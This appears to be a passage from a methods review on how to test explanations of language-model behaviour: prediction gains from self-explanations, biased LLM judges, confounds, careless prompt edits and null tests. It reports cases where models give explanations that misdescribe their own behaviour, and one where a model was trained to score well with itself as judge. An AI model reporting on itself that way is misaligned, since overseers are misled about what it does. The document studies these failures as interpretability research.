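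Systems in neighbouring fields already separate proposing explanations from testing them. In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026), which models human behaviour, a critic has instructions to find statistically significant failures of the current best model and to leave new models to others. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) has one agent propose hypotheses about a dataset and another test them, using a threshold that gets stricter as they try more versions. The proposer sees earlier results and revises its hypothesis on the same data, so a final test on fresh data would still be worthwhile.

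### Evidence from explanations of language models

The closest evidence on explanations of language models comes from CHIVE, the pipeline that edits prompts. In the more thorough version, Karvonen and colleagues tell its agent to refute the main competing explanations as well as confirm its own, and to list the refuted explanations in its report. These tests remove plausible mistakes, including some that Claude Opus 4.8 accepted when it read only the transcript.

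But the agent mostly tries to disprove rivals to its preferred explanation, and it decides for itself when a rival has failed. In the case of the misleading parameter names, it rejected a rival too readily. A separate judge then checks whether the edits match their descriptions and isolate the claimed cause, but it reviews only the experiments that the agent chose to run. Pope and colleagues also use a separate verifier, but it scores only the held-out responses it is given, which may not include responses to the prompts most likely to disprove a rule.

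Comparing CHIVE's thorough version with its less thorough one can't show how much trying to refute explanations contributes, because the thorough version also runs about twice as many experiments, collects three times as many replies per prompt and applies a stricter final check. A fair comparison would give two agents the same explanations and the same number of replies, tell only one to look for counterexamples, and score the revised explanations on edits that neither had tried.

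## Does a confident, detailed explanation predict behaviour better?

The usual way to score an explanation on prompt edits that nobody has tried yet is to give it to a person or another language model and ask how the target model will respond to the edited prompt. An explanation can be long, specific and confident in tone and still not help the reader predict the response.

### What a reader gains

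Researchers call this property *counterfactual simulatability*. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to explanations that language models write in their own words. In one case, GPT-4 answered that a BLT is hard to get in Casablanca because it contains bacon and people in Morocco seldom eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly isn't hard to find there. The explanation made a reasonable claim about Morocco but didn't correctly describe how GPT-4 answers such questions.

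Chen and colleagues measured how often readers' predictions came true. On yes/no general-knowledge questions, the figure was 81% to 84% for GPT-4's explanations and 77% for GPT-3.5's. These numbers are hard to interpret because the researchers didn't measure how well readers would have done without the explanations. Later work therefore uses the difference:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

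Suppose a reader knows that the invented warning model usually warns when asked about taking 400 mg of ibuprofen before a run. The reader must predict whether it will warn in most of its replies to each of 20 other prompts. Five are medical and contain a number, five are medical without a number, five contain a number but aren't medical, and five are neither. If the reader assumes that medical topics trigger the warning, 10 predictions are right. Telling this reader the medical rule changes none of the predictions, so the gain is zero. An explanation that gives the number rule instead raises the score to 20, a gain of 50 percentage points.

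A sharper reader who already partly suspects the numbers might get 14 right unaided. If this reader believes the medical rule, they get only 10 right, a gain of −20 points.

The gain also depends on which prompts the reader has to make predictions for. If half the prompts are medical, and a number appears in 70% of the medical prompts and 30% of the others, a reader who follows the medical rule will be right 70% of the time. That is 20 percentage points better than guessing by coin toss, even though the rule is false.

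### Training models to explain themselves

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations of its own behaviour help reader models predict that behaviour, using claims from CHIVE, their pipeline for editing prompts. Each reader saw a transcript and judged whether a particular edit would change the target model's behaviour, with or without the target's explanation. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B did not improve the predictions of any of the five readers, which ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8.

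Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with both Qwen models after training them on CHIVE's explanations, about 22,000 for the smaller model and 34,000 for the larger. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest readers but made the strongest less accurate. The researchers attribute the drop in accuracy to confident, specific claims about edits, which were often wrong.

The format of the training examples probably encouraged such claims. The examples include how far each edit changed a behaviour rate, based on experiments an agent had run. The trained model makes the same kind of claim without running any experiments. The examples also label every cause "supported" or "refuted", which leaves little room to express uncertainty. A rough hint may help a weak reader, but a strong reader already predicts fairly well from the transcript and has more to lose by deferring to a wrong hint.

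The test may understate what the models learned. A correct explanation can omit the edit, and a weak reader may not know how to apply it. In cases with a single clear trigger, the trained models named the trigger more often than the untrained ones. The researchers treat this result as preliminary because the same pipeline produced the training data and the answers.

The models did better when Karvonen and colleagues trained them to answer yes or no about one edit at a time. In the test with Reddit quarrels, this version of Qwen3-8B was asked whether removing the user's opinion would change its verdict. It answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. The version trained to write explanations had cited the opinion almost equally often in both kinds of case. The larger model was too cautious, answering yes in only 11% of the cases where the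 opinion had mattered and 0% of the others. The investigations therefore contained enough information for the small model to learn when the opinion mattered.

### Evidence that explanations help

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. They asked 18 models to make yes/no decisions on seven datasets and explain them. Typical questions were whether a patient has heart disease and whether an employee will soon leave a job. One dataset consisted of dilemmas for self-driving cars.

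For each question, they picked a similar question from the same dataset. In the six datasets with fixed features, the two questions differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age. Five other models predicted the target model's answer to the second question, knowing its answer to the first, and then predicted again after reading its explanation. There were 7,000 pairs of questions. The table shows the results for six of the 18 models, averaged over the five predictors.

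| Target model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain in points | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 6.3 | 12.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 7.8% |

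Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains from 3.8 to 10.8 points. To allow for different starting points, Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the most it could have been:

normalised gain = gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

For GPT-5.2 this is 9.6 ÷ 27.5, or 35%, so its explanations removed about a third of the errors.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. The last column shows how often this happened, which was about 7% of the time for frontier models and 13% to 15% for the two smallest models. In one example, a car could kill four men by driving straight on or four women by swerving. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men. The label "misleading" is too strong for some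 of the explanations counted, because the predictors would have been wrong without them too.

Part of the gain comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict too many changes. When the target model's answer stayed the same, predictors without the explanation wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time. With the explanation, they did so 12% to 20% of the time. A warning against predicting so many changes might have achieved some of the same improvement.

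Explanations from other models also helped predict a model's behaviour, nearly as well as its own did. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and by about two to three points for the other families. Most of the benefit therefore came from reasons that another capable model would also give for that answer.

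Mayne and colleagues take the remaining difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders don't. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of this in a different test, in which models trained to predict their own responses to edits did no better than other models trained on the same data.

### Structured decisions and odd behaviours

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the two projects' results differ because their tasks differ. Most of Mayne's questions list a few named features and require a yes-or-no answer, whereas CHIVE's claims are about unusual behaviours or mistakes in open-ended conversations.

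The choice of target model can't fully explain why the results differ, because both projects tested Qwen3-8B. Its explanations improved predictions by 8 points in Mayne's test and not at all in Karvonen's, although Mayne's test allowed it to reason at length before answering and Karvonen's did not. The strength of the predictors matters, but it doesn't fully explain the difference either. Mayne's two best predictors gained about 5 points and the other three gained 11 to 12, so a very strong predictor might gain little. Yet even Gemma-3-12B, the weakest predictor in Karvonen's test, gained nothing from the untrained models' explanations.

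Mayne's results give the suggestion some support. The average normalised gain was 43% on diabetes diagnoses but only 6% on the self-driving dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions much worse (−30%). On written questions about social stereotypes, the gain was 9% for Qwen3-32B and 3% for Gemma 3 27B. Explanations may still help outside tables of data. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar before-and-after test with human readers and LLM judges, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

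Two other differences probably contribute. CHIVE keeps only behaviours that its screening model flags as unexpected, which are the cases where a familiar reason is most likely to be wrong. Even without an explanation, Karvonen's readers saw the target's whole response, which may already include its reasons if it is long, while Mayne's predictors saw only the answer. Researchers could separate these possibilities by testing surprising decisions in tables and ordinary decisions in open-ended conversations, with the same readers for both.

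### Stated rules that don't match

Even with simple numerical data, a model can state a rule that doesn't describe its predictions. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 twenty classification tasks. Each task had 60 example points, each with two coordinates and a class, arranged in a pattern such as a circle, spiral or checkerboard. The model had to classify new points and explain the rule it was using. The researchers drew the boundary that each stated rule implied and compared it with the true pattern.

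| Predictions match the data? | Stated rule matches the data? | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Largely | No | 4 |
| No | No | 10 |

The stated rule failed to match the data in 14 of the 20 tasks. In ten of those, the model's predictions were also wrong, so the model might have been following the incorrect rule it stated. The other four tasks contain the clearest false regularities, because the predictions largely fitted the pattern and the rule didn't. Anyone who relied on the rule in those four tasks would have mispredicted the model's behaviour.

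A much plainer description would have predicted Opus's behaviour better. Garnelo and Czarnecki compared Opus's predictions on the same 20 patterns with those of standard statistical methods. Giving each new point the class of the nearest labelled point reproduced 91% of Opus's predictions. A model that behaves like this may have no neat geometrical rule to report, but asking for an explanation still produces one.

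### Does more detail help?

Each extra detail is another chance to be wrong. If an explanation contains five independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 33%. Detail can still be useful, because it gives the reader something specific to test.

The evidence so far doesn't show that longer explanations predict better. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write either a short paragraph or a full report with causes, experiments and rejected alternatives. They hoped that writing the report would help the model work out the cause, but the full reports had no consistent advantage. With the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues compared explanations averaging 135 words with the models' full written reasoning, which averaged 722. The short explanations consistently gave larger gains, perhaps because the relevant features were easier to find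 in them.

### Does stated confidence help?

An explainer's confidence is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the rules the explainer rates as 90% likely hold up when tested. Researchers could check this by having the explainer assign a probability to each rule before a held-out test, but the available evidence is less direct than that.

Mayne and colleagues asked target models to rate their confidence as high, medium or low. The average gain from the explanation was 11.9 points at high confidence, 10.2 at medium and 4.5 at low. These figures come mostly from the weaker predictors, so they are larger than many of the gains in the table of models.

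With the explanation, predictors were about as accurate when models reported medium confidence (78.8%) as when they reported high confidence (79.4%). The gain from the explanation was larger at high confidence mostly because predictors had done slightly worse without it in those cases. Low confidence did signal lower accuracy, at only 63.9%, but models reported it in just 2% of cases.

The pattern was stronger for some leading models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the gain was 16.8 points at high confidence, 8.9 at medium and 2.9 at low. Small open models showed no consistent pattern, and Qwen3-8B's explanations helped more at medium confidence than at high. Confidence was also a poor guide to whether the model's answer was correct. Across all models, high-confidence answers were right 57% of the time, compared with 68% for low-confidence answers.

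These ratings apply to a model's own decisions, not to rules about another model. Opus 4.8's probabilities for CHIVE's claims are closer to what an explainer would need to provide. Their AUC was 0.81, but AUC measures only how well they rank true claims above false ones. An explainer that gave 99% to every true claim and 95% to every false one would have a perfect AUC but would badly mislead anyone who took the 95% literally. Opus was also scoring claims that another agent had proposed, and it might score its own more leniently.

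### Whether people notice

People can find an explanation convincing even when its conclusion is false. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed five groups of 25 high-school graduates DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult science and maths problems. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correct judgements.

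| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, and that only two-sided explanations help. The direction of these effects is plausible, but the study is too small to establish it. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so the rise from 54.2% to 58.0% amounts to about four judgements. Even the 11-point difference between one-sided and two-sided explanations could easily be due to chance.

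A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had answered. Participants still found them helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, and found R1's actual reasoning helpful 57% of the time. When participants found R1's reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of its answers and judged only 56% correctly, compared with 67% when they didn't find it helpful.

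In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) cite other studies in which people found explanations of wrong answers persuasive, and warn that a plausible explanation can hide that it misdescribes the model. All of this concerns trust in a model's answers. Believing a false rule about how a model behaves is a different mistake, and people may be worse at spotting it because they can't check the rule against general knowledge.

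Chen and colleagues asked people to rate how plausible GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations were, then compared the ratings with how well each explanation predicted the model's other answers. The correlation was at most about 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The raters' scores correlated with one another at about 0.39, so noise in the ratings doesn't explain the result. If the same holds for newer models, training models on human approval of their explanations would make the explanations more appealing without making them better predictors.

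## Can a false regularity pass the checks?

Since a plausible explanation can be wrong, readers have to rely on tests, such as those using held-out data or edited prompts. A false rule can pass these tests, but it usually leaves a sign that researchers can look for.

### When the judge is wrong

Most of these tests depend on a judge. Suppose the judge recognises a share s of the real cases and wrongly reports the behaviour in a share f of the others. If s and f are the same for both sets of responses, then

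measured gap = (s − f) × true gap.

Mistakes of this kind shrink a real gap, but on average they can't create one. A judge can create a gap if its mistakes depend on the feature in the rule. Suppose the invented warning model receives only prompts without numbers, so it warns in 20% of its replies on any topic. The judge recognises every warning, but it also mistakes routine advice such as "ask a pharmacist" for a warning in 20% of the medical replies without one and 5% of the other replies without one. The measured rate is then 20% + 0.8 × 20%, or 36%, on medical prompts and 20% + 0.8 × 5%, or 24%, on the rest. The judge's mistakes alone create this 12-point gap, which appears to support the medical rule, and new prompts would reproduce it.

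In 2023, Zhong and colleagues trained their automatic judge to imitate human raters, but it still overstated all five of the differences they describe in detail.

| Rule | Gap by automatic judge | Gap by human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Obama's speeches argue for fair treatment of immigrants | 35 points | 16 points |
| Trump's speeches refer to illegal immigrants as criminals | 19 | 9 |
| One model's errors involve more informal sentences | 24 | 8 |
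| Reviews of the low-cost airline mention legroom | 38 | 16 |
| Women's happy moments mention children or family | 11 | 8 |

The judge didn't cause all of the excess, because it scored the half of the data from which the system had chosen its rules, where chance makes the chosen rules look better. Across the rules that survived, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.71, so the judge was better at ranking rules than at measuring them. Its p-values were also far smaller than the human raters', at about 10⁻⁴⁵ compared with about 0.001 for legroom. A p-value doesn't measure a judge's bias, so even a tiny one doesn't rule that bias out.

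The problem gets worse when one model both proposes descriptions and judges them. Zhong and colleagues trained the language model Flan-T5 to describe small groups of texts in ways that Flan-T5 itself would score highly. Its scores for its own descriptions rose from 0.22 to 0.37, while human raters' scores rose only from 0.07 to 0.10. Human raters can also share a proposer's biases. The researchers warn that raters who associate women with family might more readily see family as a topic in women's texts.

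A researcher can test for this bias by showing the judge the same reply under a medical prompt and a non-medical one. If the verdicts differ, the topic is affecting them. The remedy is to use a judge from a different model family, have people label a random sample from each side of the comparison, and compare the judge's error rates on the two sides.

### How good newer judges are

Newer models label text about as consistently as people do. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave 13 LLMs and three people the same yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per task. The newest model was GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

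| Tasks | Agreement among people | Agreement of LLMs with people |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The ranges leave out the oldest model, Mistral 7B, which did worse. The three people were the researchers, who neither practised nor discussed difficult cases, so a trained team would probably agree more. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) found that agreement on evaluative language was too low to rely on either human or LLM annotators, and recommends checking an LLM again for each new task.

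Good agreement on single texts doesn't guarantee the right conclusion about a difference between groups. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 LLMs relabel the data from 37 social science tasks, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong. The error rate approached 70% for results close to the significance threshold. Errors were no less common on tasks where people agreed well.

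These models are older than the best ones in Nakamura's study, and the two studies define errors differently. Baumann and colleagues treat human labels as correct, while Nakamura and colleagues argue that some texts have no single right label, so some of the 31% may come from defensible readings. Even so, a conclusion is a weak basis for a rule about a model if it changes depending on the judge.

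The choice of judge and instructions also leaves room for manipulation. By choosing among the LLMs and a few paraphrases of the instructions, a researcher could have obtained a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses with no true effect. Researchers should fix the rule, the judge and the judge's instructions before the test. A small sample of human labels is a useful safeguard, since using 100 of them without any LLM labels kept false positives to around 10%.

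### When the rule is too vague to fail

Sometimes judges disagree because the rule is unclear. For one task in Nakamura's study, three people looked for references to an adversary's domestic politics. Their agreement was only 0.27 at first, but it rose to 0.64 after they rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions, explicit exclusions and guidance on mixed cases. Several LLMs reached 0.54 to 0.64 with the new instructions, though two small, older models did worse.

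An explainer's rules rarely come with instructions for classifying borderline cases. "The model warns on medical questions" doesn't settle whether a question about running with a sore knee is medical. A judge that decides after seeing the reply can count the question as medical if the model warns and exclude it if the model doesn't.

A rule can also pass because it combines many claims. Pope and colleagues found that their test, which rewards rules that help tell two models apart, favours long sentences that combine claims about tone, style and content. One such rule is that the original model digresses, contradicts itself and sometimes endorses problematic statements, while the altered model reasons step by step and stresses its ethical limits. If step-by-step reasoning were enough to identify the altered model, the rule could pass even if some of the other claims were false. Testing each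 claim separately would avoid this problem. Pope and colleagues have an LLM break the rules down into themes, but they don't test the themes.

They also measured how often a rule passes without naming the real change. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite one of 36 personas through a hidden instruction, then compared it with the same model without the persona. Nearly every set of prompts produced a rule that passed, but only about 65% of the sets produced one that named the persona. The other rules usually described related, less specific traits, and their average AUC was still 0.90, compared with 0.96 for the rules that named the persona. Many of these vaguer rules may be true, but they would mislead a reader about what had changed.

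Disagreement among several LLM judges is a sign of vagueness that takes little effort to check. In Nakamura's more reliable tasks, the LLMs disagreed more than three times as much on texts that the three people disagreed about as on other texts. If rewriting the rule doesn't settle the unclear cases, Nakamura and colleagues suggest counting them both ways. Suppose 100 replies to medical prompts include 50 clear warnings and 20 unclear cases, while 100 replies to other prompts include 45 and 10. The warning rate is then between 50% and 70% on medical prompts and between 45% and 55% on the others. The gap could be anything from −5 to 25 percentage points, so these replies can't confirm the rule.

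### When a confound survives in new data

A confound is something that accompanies the supposed cause and produces the effect, as numbers do in the invented example. Held-out data drawn from the same source contain the same confound, so the medical rule passed that test. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) cites a political example. National parks aren't a partisan issue, but talk of them helps predict a US politician's party because public land is unevenly spread across the states.

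Xu and colleagues' method, like Jiang and colleagues', uses a sparse autoencoder's features to find a pattern and an LLM to put it into words. Ordinarily, the software selects the features that best separate the two collections. Xu and colleagues change this step by having the researcher name a possible confound. The software groups the texts by that confound and subtracts each group's average from the values in that group, leaving only differences within groups. It also gives small groups extra weight.

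For the warning model, the groups would be prompts with numbers and prompts without them. Their average warning rates are 80% and 20%, and these rates are the same for medical and non-medical prompts. Once the software subtracts these averages, the medical rule's 24-point gap disappears.

This version assumes that a difference has the same direction in every group. A second version estimates a separate effect for each group, for cases where the direction reverses. The researchers tested both on summaries of bills from the US Congress, arranged so that they knew the right answers. The scores below measure how close the proposed rules came to the right ones, where 1 means the same and 0.5 means related. In the first three columns, the topics of interest become rarer in one of the two collections.

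| Method | 50% | 35% | 20% | Direction reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary selection | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Subtract group averages and reweight | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Separate effect for each group | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| LLM reads sample texts | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| LLM reads sample texts with group labels | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

Each version did best in the situation the researchers designed it for, so the user has to know which situation applies. Showing an LLM the group labels hardly helped, which suggests that telling an explainer about a confound does not replace adjusting for it.

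The evidence from real data is more limited. Xu and colleagues compared the first version of their method with ordinary selection on congressional speeches and on transcripts of maths lessons. For the lessons, they adjusted for how much time teachers spent managing behaviour. Ordinary selection produced a rule about teachers enforcing compliance, while the new method produced one about students explaining concepts to each other. Experts rated the rules that only the new method found at 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 2.5 for those found only by ordinary selection, but there were just five such rules per method.

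The method's main limitation is that it can't identify a confound nobody has named. A second LLM could list features that tend to accompany the supposed trigger, and the researcher could check whether the gap shrinks within each group. Researchers still need edited prompts for confounds that nobody lists.

### When an edit changes too much

A careless edit to a prompt can make a false causal rule look proven. Suppose a researcher asks an LLM to make "Can I take 400 mg of ibuprofen before a run?" non-medical, and the LLM writes "Can I eat a banana before a run?" The warning rate falls from 80% to 20%, as the medical rule predicts, but only because the edit also removed the number.

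CHIVE has a filter for such edits. Karvonen and colleagues explain that some occur because an agent tests several factors together, and others because it accidentally changes parts of a long transcript. The judge that describes each edit isn't given the edit's result, so the description can't reveal it.

Disagreement between versions of the same edit is a warning sign. Another non-medical version, "Can I eat 400 g of bananas before a run?", would leave the warning rate at 80%. Researchers should have several versions written independently and use software to list every word that changed. They can also try a placebo edit, which rewrites about as much of the prompt but keeps the supposed trigger. If the placebo changes the behaviour rate just as much, the trigger probably isn't responsible.

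### When the test prompts aren't like real ones

Suppose a model warns on 80% of medical questions that contain a number and 20% of those that don't. An LLM writes the questions for both the proposing step and the held-out test, and 95% of them contain a number because they mention a dose. The model warns on 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20%, or 77%, of these questions, so the rule that it usually warns on medical questions passes the test easily. If only 10% of questions from a hospital's patients contain a number, the model warns on 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20%, or 26%, of the patients' questions.

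Pope and colleagues got very different results from different prompts when they examined a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 rules proposed from prompts about personality and values passed. About 10 of 50 passed when the prompts asked the model to complete sentences about people and other subjects, and these rules showed that the altered model's completions were vaguer and less accurate. Anyone who used only the personality prompts would have concluded that the training had no side effects.

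Even prompts from real users may not be typical after filtering. CHIVE drops conversations shorter than 400 characters because short prompts tend to produce simple, generic behaviour. It would skip the ibuprofen question, which is 44 characters long. The remedy is to test the rule on a random sample from the setting where people will rely on it, and to report the behaviour rate separately for each source of prompts.

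### Running the method where there is nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis didn't correct for the number of places tested, it found some in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of AI need the same kind of control. A researcher should run the whole method on something with nothing to explain and count the findings.

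The paper mostly concerns models' internal activity, where many methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. In one experiment, simple classifiers used the internal activity of BERT, an older language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. At every layer, they did far better than guessing but not significantly better than classifiers that used copies of BERT with random weights.

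The proposed framework also applies to behaviour. It treats an explanation as an estimate from limited data, and asks researchers to state which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations they allow, and how they measure error. The quality of an explanation is then

error = average difference between the explanation's answers and the model's actual behaviour.

For the warning model, each question might be how often the model warns on a given prompt. If two explanations tie for the lowest error, the researcher can't choose between them from the data and should report both. The medical rule and the number rule tie this way on the six original prompts.

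Shuffled labels provide a simple null test for an explainer that compares two models. For each prompt, the researcher tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the labels "model A" and "model B" on the two replies. The labels now carry no information, so any rule about them is false. The researcher runs the whole method on the shuffled data, from proposing rules to testing them on held-out prompts, and counts how many rules pass. After B shuffled runs,

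p = (1 + number of shuffled runs that did at least as well as the real run) ÷ (B + 1).

Suppose eight rules pass in the real run, and 20 shuffled runs produce 1.5 passing rules on average and never more than four. Then p is 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8%, and perhaps one or two of the eight rules come from noise. Each shuffled run should repeat the proposing step, because searching through many possible rules produces some that pass by luck. Pope and colleagues spent about nine cents to propose and test each rule, so 20 shuffled runs with 135 rules each would cost about $240. Unlike Google DeepMind's test with two identical models, shuffling needs no new replies.

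For a rule about triggers, the researcher would shuffle the record of which replies contained a warning. The medical rule would pass this test, because its 24-point gap is much larger than any that random shuffling is likely to produce. A stricter version shuffles the record separately for prompts with numbers and prompts without them. This preserves the effect of numbers, so the shuffled data also show a gap of about 24 points between medical and other prompts, and the medical rule fails. Neither version reveals a judge that over-reports warnings in medical replies, because shuffling its verdicts removes its bias along with any real effect.

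A null test also shows what score a method can get without finding anything. Xu and colleagues set a baseline by splitting 20 texts into arbitrary halves and having an LLM describe the difference. These meaningless descriptions scored 0.28 to 0.42 for similarity to the right answers. In the hardest of the first three conditions, ordinary selection scored 0.39 and arbitrary halves scored 0.35, so without the baseline, ordinary selection's score could be mistaken for partial success.

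### What strict tests throw away

Every safeguard against false rules makes it easier to miss true ones, especially when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 3% of its replies to prompts with a certain trigger and in 1% of its replies to other prompts. With n prompts of each kind and one reply to each, the standard error of the measured gap is

√((0.03 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ n).

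With 500 prompts of each kind, the standard error is about 0.88 percentage points. The true gap of two points is 2.26 standard errors, and a single test at the 5% level requires 1.96. The chance of detecting the effect is Φ(2.26 − 1.96), or about 62%, where Φ is the normal distribution function. A Bonferroni correction lowers this chance further as the number of rules grows.

| Prompts of each kind | One rule | 20 rules | 100 rules |
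|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 62% | 22% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 57% | 39% |
| 2,000 | over 99% | 93% | 85% |

These figures assume a perfect judge. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a single rule, a researcher would need about 765 prompts of each kind. If the judge wrongly labels 5% of harmless replies as containing dangerous advice, the number rises to about 2,800. So the judge's random mistakes can easily hide a true rule, even though they can't create a false one. Baumann and colleagues found that LLM labels led to missed effects more often than to false ones. Statistical corrections for labelling errors reduced false positives but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

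Choosing better prompts can raise the chance of detecting the effect more than loosening the threshold. If the dangerous advice is mostly about money, the model might give it on 30% of investment questions with the trigger and 10% without it. About 60 prompts with the trigger and 60 without it would then give an 80% chance of detecting the effect, though the result would apply only to investment questions.

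Researchers can also avoid treating a failed test as proof that a rule is false. Suppose that in the test with 500 prompts of each kind, the dangerous advice appears 15 times with the trigger and five times without it. The p-value is about 2.4%, so the rule fails if it is one of 20 rules tested. But the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 0.3 to 3.7 percentage points, and because the advice is dangerous, that is a good reason to collect more replies.
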